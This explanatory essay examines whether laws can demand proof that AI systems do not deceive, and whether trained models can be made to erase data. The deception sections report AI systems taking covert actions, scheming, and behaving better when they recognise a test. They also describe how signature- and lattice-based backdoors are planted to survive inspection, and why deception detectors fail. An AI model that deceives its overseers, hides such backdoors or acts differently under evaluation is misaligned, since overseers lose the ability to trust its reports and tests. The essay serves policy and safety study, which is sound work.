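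To tell habit from strategy, an observer has to change what the target believes and see whether the behavior changes. A dog that whines to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner plainly doubts that it needs to go out, has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Researchers can run similar experiments on a model by varying its prompt.

A statute that simply forbade "deception" might cover all of these cases and flattery too. Developers can measure how much a model flatters and train it to flatter less. Strategic deception is harder to measure, because a model capable of it could behave well whenever it detected a test.

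### What developers would have to show

A developer might claim that it found no deception in its tests, that deception is unlikely, or that deception is impossible. The first claim is easy to make truthfully, because weak tests can miss deception. The second requires enough trials without deception to support a stated rate, and the third requires an argument covering every input the system could ever receive.

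The most demanding proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. The first statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), holds that developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross certain red lines. Stuart Russell, one of the conveners, openly described a conditional ban when he said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

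IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a later meeting in Beijing, made deception one of the red lines. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines, which include copying itself without approval and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The rule does not cover all deception, such as a chatbot lying about a birthday. But it applies to what a system can do, so a system that could deceive its designers in this way would cross the line even if it never did so.

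Under the Beijing statement, developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" compliance, for example through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A developer could therefore rely on tests if the regulator found them convincing. A third statement, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, used firmer wording, saying that developers "must demonstrate" to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines, but it did not specify mathematical proof either. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* seeks an international agreement on red lines that are "clear and verifiable".

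American legislators have asked for less. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour meant to deceive a system's designers or operators, such as by hiding its true capabilities. Anyone who released a very large model without joining a government testing programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as barring release until a model meets "required safety criteria". A developer in the programme would have to hand over what officials asked for, including the model's weights if necessary, but could then release the model even if the testers had caught it scheming.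 Officials would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, and those rules might include a pass mark.

The July 2026 U.S. House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, sets a balancing standard: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. A model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, counts as a critical safety incident if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

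California has already enacted a similar definition in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer among the incidents the law covers. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law thus assumes that models will sometimes deceive their developers.

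Neither SB 53 nor the two federal bills require a developer to prove that deception is impossible. The IDAIS statements would allow a regulator to insist on such a proof, because they let the regulator decide what is convincing.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People who think such a proof is impossible often cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

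No checker can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever print a particular lie. For any program P, a developer could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints the lie. The new program would print the lie if P finishes, and only then. A checker that could always detect the lie could therefore tell whether any program finishes or runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

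The theorem rules out a universal checker, but developers can still prove things about individual programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints the time will never print the lie. A regulator could do without a universal checker by accepting only programs that come with a valid proof, though this would mean rejecting some harmless ones. Engineers who wanted approval would then design their programs from the start so that they could be proved to meet the rule.

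Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a language model that accepts a limited amount of text and gives an answer of limited length, because such a model always finishes. In principle, someone could check every prompt, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many for any computer. If the model can also run other programs and store unlimited notes, the whole system can behave like a general-purpose computer, and the theorem becomes relevant. Even then, it does not rule out a proof about that particular system. A critic who cites the theorem against a rule therefore needs to show that the rule demands a method that works for every system.

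### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptography provides a stronger objection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as changing the last few digits of the amount requested. The company could then tell applicants what to change, for a fee.

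One way to build the backdoor is with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks for a valid signature hidden in the least significant digits of the application's numbers and reverses the decision if it finds one. A tester who lacks the key and can only submit applications has no practical way to find even one on which the altered model and the original differ. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor.

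An inspector who could read the model's code might notice the extra component. For two simple kinds of model, however, the paper describes backdoors that a company can plant while following the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, by tampering only with the initial random numbers. An inspector with all the weights and training data still cannot efficiently tell the altered model from one trained without tampering, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

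These results concern a trainer who hides something on purpose. They do not show that deceptive habits a model picks up during ordinary training would be equally well hidden, since nobody would have designed the concealment. They also suggest a remedy. The company cannot hide this kind of backdoor if the inspector supplies the random numbers and can verify that the company ran the agreed procedure with them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such verification takes considerably more resources than the training itself. It also works only when the customer already knows which procedure to use, and customers of companies that train advanced models are paying for expertise as well as computing power.

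An attacker can also plant a backdoor by slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved a more encouraging result about this method in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the secret trigger enters the model only through the examples' labels, then training the model amounts to learning the trigger from examples, and an inspector with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the inspector's success rose together when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

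The proof assumes that the inspector already has examples of the trigger, so it does not help someone who only suspects that a backdoor exists. It also does not contradict the earlier paper, whose backdoors enter through the random numbers or direct changes to the model.

### Whether new attacks on lattices weaken the result

One backdoor that survives full inspection relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a new attack on some lattice problems, so the assumption behind the backdoor needs checking.

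The attack leaves the backdoor intact because the backdoor relies on general lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, the attack needs a large quantum computer and exploits extra algebraic structure that only one family, called module lattices, has. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them. CIRG also mentions slightly faster conventional attacks based on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, but these also target structured lattices.

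The other backdoors do not depend on lattices. The signature method works with any secure signature scheme, so a company could switch schemes if one failed. The second backdoor that survives inspection relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data. A later discovery could still break any of these assumptions and might expose some hidden backdoors, but it would not provide a way to prove that a model is honest.

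### A detector that is usually wrong when it fires

A regulator that gave up on proof might require developers to run a deception detector, such as a program that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm. Suppose the detector catches 99 per cent of deceptive replies and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones, and one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million replies:

| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies |
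|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct. The detector is still useful, because a person who checks the flagged replies will find a deceptive one in about every 102, instead of one in every 10,000 if they checked replies at random. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Running a second detector of the same quality on the flagged replies would have nearly the same effect, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if engineers developed them on the same examples.

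A rule that treated every alarm as a violation would stop honest systems too, because a system that never deceived anyone would have less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500 test replies without an alarm.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses no more than 1 per cent of deceptive replies, a developer would also need to test it on about 300 replies known to be deceptive, and it would have to catch them all. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not have such examples.

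### Why researchers cannot label the examples

Developers train chatbots to be honest, so researchers who want examples of deception usually put a model in a story. In one widely used test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility under the White House. Only the agent knows about a recent incident there, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, which the test counts as a lie. But the model also described its own "ramrod straight" posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it may have been writing dialogue for a character who lies rather than lying to the user. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether prompts like this were realistic, the larger ones mostly said they were not, and Gemini often named an AI safety researcher as the likely author.

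Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so under questioning and usually stopped only when given strong contrary evidence. It stopped much more easily when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. The researchers suspect that the first prompt had changed the model's beliefs about itself, in which case its false answers were sincere.

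In another experiment, researchers asked models a question about viruses and warned them that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often chose a wrong answer, which looks like deception for a good cause. But it then told the user that it was deliberately obstructing the plan. A system that meant to deceive the user would probably not have revealed this, and Gemma may have been trying to refuse while following an instruction to reply with a single letter.

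Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes the reasoning states a plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues accept this as good evidence of deception in the models of 2025. But a detector that passes a test built from these cases may only have learned to recognise deception that a model spells out, and a more capable model might not spell it out. Counting any statement that a model "believes" to be false as deception, whatever the model's purpose, does not avoid the difficulty, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

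None of this shows that detectors fail. One of them may work very well, but its developer could not prove it to a regulator.

### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, avoided the question of belief by counting something narrower, "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports problems of this kind in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

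They then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other researchers independently built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, to test the models in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

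This is roughly a 30-fold improvement, but OpenAI reports that rare, serious failures remained. At o3's new rate, a million similar tasks would still produce about 4,000 covert actions. The training had less effect in conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where a separate measure of deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. A developer's chance of meeting a legal limit of, say, 1 per cent would depend heavily on which test the law required.

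Successful training also makes the remaining cases harder to catch. If the imaginary detector above had been used on o3 in these tests, about 94 per cent of its alarms would have been correct before the training and about 28 per cent afterwards, even though the detector was the same.

More seriously, the models sometimes recognised the tests. A model took covert actions more often when researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. Both the anti-scheming training and ordinary training unrelated to scheming made the models more aware of testing. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it.

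This weakens both the claim that deception is impossible and the claim that it is unlikely. The 3/n bound does not help if a system can tell a test from real use, because even a million clean trials may then be weak evidence of how it will behave after release. The figures come from 2025 models, so a regulator would need to repeat the measurements on current ones.

### The case for provable safety

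The best argument for requiring proof is that it avoids the weaknesses of testing. A valid proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try, and a system cannot obtain one just by behaving well during an inspection. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case in a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, and proposed that powerful AI should run only on hardware and software that carry proofs of compliance with human requirements. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, and the checking program can be small enough for people to understand completely. An untrusted AI system could therefore write the proof, because the checker would reject any false step.

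*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a general approach that combines a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system will stay within the specification. When certainty is not possible, the guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to each dose, the specification would set the lowest safe blood sugar level, and the verifier would show that the controller keeps the patient above that level.

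The paper also argues from existing law, which holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards. Some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous, it argues, so their developers should have to meet standards at least as strict. Above certain thresholds of risk or capability, the paper would place the burden of proof on the developer, whose evidence must justify "high confidence that the AI system is safe". This standard is demanding but does not require certainty. The paper argues that some lines of research could plausibly produce such guarantees while leaving the systems competitive with AI that lacks them.

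Under the programme, a large language model could write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. The developer could then release the program and keep the model in the laboratory, without having to prove anything about the model. This avoids the worst of the backdoor problem, because no one has to search a finished network for hidden faults. Goldwasser and colleagues describe that problem as a major obstacle to certifying finished models. They show that a classifier with a weakness near every input can be indistinguishable from one with no weaknesses.

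Critics of the programme reply that a proof about a model of the world is only as good as that model. Doctors can check equations for blood sugar against measurements from patients. To prove that a chatbot will not deceive, engineers would need equations for what people believe after reading its answers, and nobody has any that are accurate enough. The programme is therefore more convincing for machines with a narrow job in a well-understood setting than for systems that talk to people about any subject.

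### The proof or the definition

AI systems now produce proofs of major results that a computer can check line by line, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the new findings about lattices. This makes it much harder to object, as critics could until recently, that nobody would ever manage to write proofs as long and difficult as these rules require. If a legislature asked for proof today, a developer could use very powerful provers to attempt it.

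The developer would need a precise statement to prove, such as "for every input x, the system's answer to x is not deceptive." Mathematicians know how to handle "for every input", but "deceptive" needs a definition. Under a definition based on the poker example, an answer is deceptive if it leads the listener to a false belief, the system represents that belief as false, and the system would have answered differently if it had expected the listener not to believe it. The first condition requires a theory of how the listener forms beliefs. The second requires a way to read the system's beliefs from billions of weights. The third requires someone to decide which changes to the situation count as changing the system's expectations. Smith and colleagues could not settle these points even for single examples.

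A simpler definition can be worse than none, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the law defined deception as asserting something false. A system that told a programmer it had run all the tests, but not that half of them had failed, would mislead her and still comply with the law.

The claim that a system does not deceive is probably false for present language models, which is a more basic difficulty than defining deception or proving its absence. After their special training, o3 and o4-mini still took covert actions in a few tests per thousand, so no prover, however powerful, can prove that they never do. Developers would first have to build systems that do not deceive. Even then, a short proof might not exist, because a network's good behaviour may depend on billions of weights and have no simple explanation.

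Developers could prove narrower guarantees. OpenAI says that the most common deception in current use is simple, such as a model reporting that it has finished a task when it has not. Engineers could build a coding assistant in which the model cannot write the line that reports test results, and a small separate program copies the results from the test log. They could then prove that the line always matches the log, whatever the model does or "believes". The model might still mislead the programmer elsewhere in its message. A legislature could require guarantees of this kind now for facts that matter, such as whether a payment went through. If it required proof that a chatbot could never deceive anyone in open conversation, no developer could comply, and the rule would in effect ban general-purpose chatbots.

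## Rules that learned data be completely erased

A company can delete a customer's record from a database in seconds. Doing so does not change a model already trained on that record. The company can delete the model too, but it usually has no way to remove one person's data from a large model and keep the rest, because training spreads the record's effects across the weights. Researchers in machine unlearning are looking for ways to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on the chosen data.

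### What the GDPR asks of a trained model

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have a company erase their personal data, for example when they withdraw consent, or when the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including some for research and for data a company must keep by law. Article 17 does not mention AI models. Computer scientists often assume it covers them, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that lawyers still dispute this. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a company to delete a whole model because one person asked would be an extreme reading of the article, since the model also learned from thousands of other people.

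Much depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (EDPB, 2024). It says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even though the weights look nothing like the original text, and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" probability that someone could extract that person's data from the weights and an "insignificant" probability that prompts would bring the data out, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so they may test a public model more rigorously than one that only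 a company's staff can access.

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If it is not anonymous, an authority that finds the training unlawful can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this would be proportionate. The European Data Protection Board lets authorities consider the gravity of the breach, whether retraining would cure it, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. European regulators have therefore not demanded complete erasure regardless of feasibility or proportionality.

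The test for anonymity is harder to satisfy. The developer has to supply the evidence, but the training data for a model trained on the web may include the names of hundreds of millions of people, and no developer can attempt an extraction for each of them. If "any data subject" is read literally, a model might meet the requirement, but nobody could prove that it did. An authority could avoid this problem by accepting tests on a well-chosen sample of people.

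Courts have begun to disagree about a similar question in copyright law, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. Neither case concerned personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's.

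### Orders to delete the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has avoided the technical problem by ordering companies to delete entire models. Its best-known case, from 2021, concerned Everalbum, which developed the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users who closed their accounts that they would lose their photos, but kept the photos indefinitely. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that Everalbum also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. The final order required Everalbum to destroy any models "developed in whole or in part" from biometric data it had collected from Ever's users, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

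Everalbum had to delete its model rather than make it unlearn data. Any company can delete a file, so such an order can be met. It explicitly bans one model, but the company may build another from lawfully obtained data. The FTC later proposed similar terms for Amazon's Ring cameras and for an education technology company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*.

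The words "in whole or in part" suited a facial recognition system that Everalbum had built with its own users' photos. Applied to a general-purpose model trained on billions of documents, they would require deleting the entire model because of a single unlawfully collected photo. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that the remedy is often inappropriate, partly because regulators and litigants now seek it against AI systems that cause harm through how they are used, regardless of their training data. The FTC may be losing interest in the remedy. In 2026 it settled a case against the dating companies OkCupid and Match without requiring them to delete any data, and Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes Commissioner Meador as saying that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

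### Retraining, in full or in part

One certain way to make a model unlearn a person's data is to remove the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch. This method, which researchers call exact unlearning, works because the new weights cannot reflect documents that were not used to train them.

How practical retraining is depends on the deadline. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, which it can extend to 90. Suppose this deadline applied to models, training took 30 days, and each run cost $63 million, the estimate for GPT-4 that a California Senate committee cited. A request that arrived just after a run had started would have to wait for the next one. To answer everyone within 45 days, the developer would have to start a new run every 15 days, or about 24 a year, at a cost of $1.5 billion. With 90 days, it would need about six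 runs a year, costing roughly $380 million. If training took 50 days, the developer could not meet the 45-day deadline however much it spent. A rule like this would force most companies other than the richest out of the market.

Sharded training reduces the retraining needed for a single deletion. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known version, SISA. The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' predictions. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data. The developer also saves copies of each model during training, so retraining can start from the last copy made before training reached the deleted record.

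With 20 shards, one deletion takes a twentieth of the work of full retraining. But after k random deletions, the probability that a given shard is untouched is (1 − 1/20)^k, which falls quickly as k grows.

| Deletions handled together | Probability that a given shard is untouched | Average number of shards to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 20 |

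If the developer handled 1,000 requests one at a time, it would retrain a shard 1,000 times, which is as much work as 50 full training runs. If it handled them in one batch, it would do the work of one full run, as would a developer without shards. Sharding therefore helps less as requests become more common, and batching helps more.

The table also applies to a single person whose name appears on 100 web pages. If those pages are scattered at random across the shards, one deletion request affects almost every shard. A developer could put everything about one person in the same shard, but only if it knew whom each page was about. Finding a person's data is difficult in any case. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photos should cover family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background.

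Sharding can also make the combined system less accurate, because each small model learns from only a fraction of the data. And the developer has to choose the method before training, so it cannot help with models already trained without it.

### Guarantees that come with a number

Certified unlearning changes the existing weights and offers a mathematical guarantee in place of full retraining. Let U be the model after unlearning and R a model that the developer trained without the deleted data. Both are partly random, because training involves random choices. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

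Pr[U is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R is in S] + δ

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is for anyone to tell the two kinds of model apart.

Suppose δ is zero, and an investigator receives a model that is equally likely to be U or R. If ε is 0.1, even a perfect analysis of the weights cannot make the investigator more than 52.5 per cent sure which it is. If ε is 1, the limit is 73 per cent, and if ε is 5, it is 99.3 per cent. A law that required "certified" unlearning without setting ε would allow a value so large that the guarantee means almost nothing.

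Most certified methods start by estimating how far the weights would move if the developer retrained without the deleted record, often with the same mathematics used for training data attribution. They shift the weights by that amount and add random noise to hide the remaining error. The developer needs an upper bound on that error to know how much noise to add. These bounds are easiest to prove for convex models such as logistic regression, whose loss surface is bowl-shaped, unlike a neural network's.

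Some recent methods cover neural networks. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues describe several that require a smooth error surface and one that does not, although the noise it adds can noticeably reduce accuracy as the number of weights grows. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) report that most of the theory still concerns convex models with few weights, and that the fundamental limits of unlearning are largely unknown. A regulator could therefore demand a certificate today for a credit-scoring formula, but not for a large language model.

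### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Developers can neither certify a large language model nor afford to retrain it often, so they adjust the one they have. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these approximate methods, divides them into removal methods, which try to eliminate the knowledge from the weights, and suppression methods, which leave it there but try to keep it out of the answers.

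The simplest removal method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers a measure of error called the loss, −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text that the developer wants the model to forget. But the loss has no upper limit. It is 2.3 when P is one in ten, 6.9 when P is one in a thousand and 13.8 when P is one in a million. The computer can go on raising it long after the model has stopped producing the text, and can ruin the model's other abilities in the process. Developers therefore add a second term that penalises the model for getting worse on data it should keep:

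total loss = −(loss on the data to forget) + λ × (loss on the data to keep)

The number λ sets the balance between forgetting the targeted text and keeping everything else. Another variant, negative preference optimisation, slows the damage to the model by shrinking the training updates as the text to be forgotten becomes less likely.

Suppression methods include training the model to answer "I don't know", training it on wrong answers, and disturbing its internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's answers. Ren and colleagues review evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it.

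### Trying to get the knowledge back

A tester can distinguish removal from suppression by trying to recover the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied unlearning methods to language models, fine-tuned the models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, and then asked about other facts from the same set. For knowledge from the models' original training, accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The other facts could not be worked out from the ones used in the fine-tuning, so the information must still have been in the weights.

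Lee, Kim and Kim found the same pattern in image recognition in *Erase at the Core* (2026). They took a model that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and used various methods to make it forget 100 of them. They then measured how often the model still recognised the forgotten categories and how much information about them remained in its inner layers. The second measure is scaled so that the original model scores 1 and a model retrained without the 100 categories scores 0.

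| Model | Accuracy on forgotten categories | Information left in inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 1.00 |
| COLA | 0% | 0.87 |
| DUCK | 0.04% | 0.54 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0% | 0.40 |
| Erase at the Core | 0% | 0.05 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0% | 0.00 |

A regulator who looked only at the answers would have passed every method in the table. Yet the COLA model kept most of the information, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which retraining only the last layer of such models recovered much of the lost accuracy. Their own method, Erase at the Core, applies unlearning to several layers at once. It comes close to full retraining but loses between two and three percentage points of accuracy on new pictures from the remaining categories. This is progress, but forgetting all pictures of a category is a different task from forgetting one person. The researchers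 could also compare their results with a retrained model, which few developers of large language models could afford to build for that purpose.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested language models as well as image models. They built training sets in which each item had several near-copies, such as paraphrases of the same question and answer, and tried to make the models forget the original. Most methods left much of the original's influence, because the models had also learned the same content from the near-copies. Even retraining image models from scratch did not remove all of that influence.

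Xu and colleagues conclude that current methods fall short of the complete removal that privacy law demands, but the law's text requires less than they claim. If the paraphrases concern the person requesting erasure, a request under Article 17 can cover them too, and the developer's mistake was failing to find them. If they concern other people, that person's request does not require the developer to erase them.

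Speed has become less of an obstacle. The method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, forget particular people and other entities in under eight minutes. It also lets a company delete a person's data as soon as they ask. Most unlearning methods need the data they are meant to erase, and companies often collect requests into batches, so they may keep the data for months after a request. With this method, the developer instead saves one summary from the end of training, the overall push of the whole dataset on the model's weights. Subtracting the push of the data the company still holds gives the push of the deleted data.

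However, the result only approximates a retrained model, and a regulator would have trouble checking how close it is. According to Maleki and colleagues, researchers do not yet know how reliable tests for leftover data are in very large models. If one tester cannot recover the data, that is evidence that the data are hard to reach, but another may succeed with a different technique.

### Deleted facts that return

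A model could still output a deleted fact even if the data containing it were perfectly removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A developer can remove every document that contains the number and retrain, but the model may still produce it because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They also cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because people had shared holiday photographs of the character.

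Users can restore deleted knowledge by putting it in a prompt. After a developer erases a chemical recipe from a model, the model can still explain the recipe to someone who pastes it in, as long as its general knowledge of chemistry remains. Models can also infer facts that are missing from their training data. Suppose a woman has her medical records deleted, but the training data still contain the records of many similar patients. If a user enters her age, address and occupation, the model may correctly guess her illness. The developer could prevent this only by deleting other people's data or restricting the model's answers about anyone's health.

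These examples rule out a guarantee about everything a model might say. In each case, though, the model got the information from another source, so the examples don't show that retraining fails to erase a person's data. A legislature can require a developer to stop using someone's data, and the developer can comply by retraining the model without it. If the law also requires that the model never reveal the same fact from any source, it becomes a rule about outputs, and compliance is hard to prove because the developer must show that a failure will never happen.

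### How one deletion can expose someone else

Another objection is that exact retraining can reveal the data of people who never asked for deletion. Computer scientists in the United States and Israel showed this in February 2026 in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues).

Suppose five employees earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and their employer publishes the median, $50,000. Alice, who earns $60,000, has her record deleted. With four salaries left, the employer follows the convention of publishing the lower of the two middle values, $40,000. Alice has now learned a colleague's salary that she could not have learned before.

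Because a critic could object that a median always reveals somebody's value, Cohen and colleagues look for a task that is safe until the deletions begin. One example is a database that counts how many times each value occurs and publishes only how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker who wants to know whether a stranger's record contains the value 7 has entered three records of 7 in advance. The database now holds three or four 7s, which leave a remainder of 0 or 1, so the value 7 does not add to the published total in either case. The attacker then deletes two of the three records. If the stranger's record contains a 7, two 7s remain and the published total rises by one. Otherwise, one remains and the total stays the same.

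The database could add a little random noise to each count it publishes, which would protect everybody if it published only one count. But an attacker can delete records in many combinations and compare the results. The paper proves that, for one such task, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset if the database recalculates its answer exactly after every deletion.

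The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but it does not show that chatbots leak in this way. The attacker has to see the model after each deletion, which is much harder if a developer releases a new one only every few months. Still, a law that required only that erasure produce the model that would have existed without the data would permit some systems that expose everyone whose data remains. Cohen and colleagues propose an additional condition, that deletions should reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first model and the deleted records already reveal. They show that some existing methods satisfy it.

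### Whether the law needs complete erasure

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that researchers are trying to meet a stricter standard of erasure than the law requires. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so a company can satisfy an erasure request by making the person's data anonymous. They propose training a model first on an anonymised version of the data and then, more briefly, on the original data. When someone asks for deletion, the company goes back to the model trained only on anonymised data and repeats the second stage without that person's record.

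The strength of this guarantee depends on the anonymisation. Under one form the researchers use, an intruder has at most a 1/k chance of matching a person to a record. If k is 10, that chance could be one in ten, which an authority would be unlikely to call "insignificant". The researchers tested their method on tables and images. Web pages are harder to anonymise because a person's name, job and illness may appear anywhere in the text.

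Blocking a model's answers may sometimes be enough to satisfy an erasure rule. In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries. It also required measures that would prevent, or at least "seriously discourage", people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the name of the person who had requested their removal. Bogen and colleagues read the ruling as not necessarily requiring Google to delete the underlying data. An AI developer could argue that a filter on its chatbot does the same job. But the developer has copied the data and used them to build a product, whereas Google was linking to pages that other people had published.

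Whether a remedy is adequate depends on the complaint. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, mainly needed the story to stop appearing in the chatbot's answers. Someone whose photos a company used without consent may not care about the model's output and may want the company to stop benefiting from the photos. Filtering the output would not help that person. It may even require the company to keep the data, since software that blocks a phone number needs a record of the number.

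### Who should bear the cost

Newatia and colleagues write that lawmakers "cannot demand the implementation of technically-infeasible solutions". European regulators do not entirely agree, since their taskforce on ChatGPT rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. The regulators have a good reason, because if difficulty excused a company from erasing data, the companies that mixed their data most thoroughly and kept the worst records would have to erase the least.

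In the United States, FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter wrote that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from algorithms built with them, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Her colleague Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction". On this view, a company that trained on stolen photos cannot defend its model by saying that the photos are now hard to remove, because it created the difficulty and can train a new model without them.

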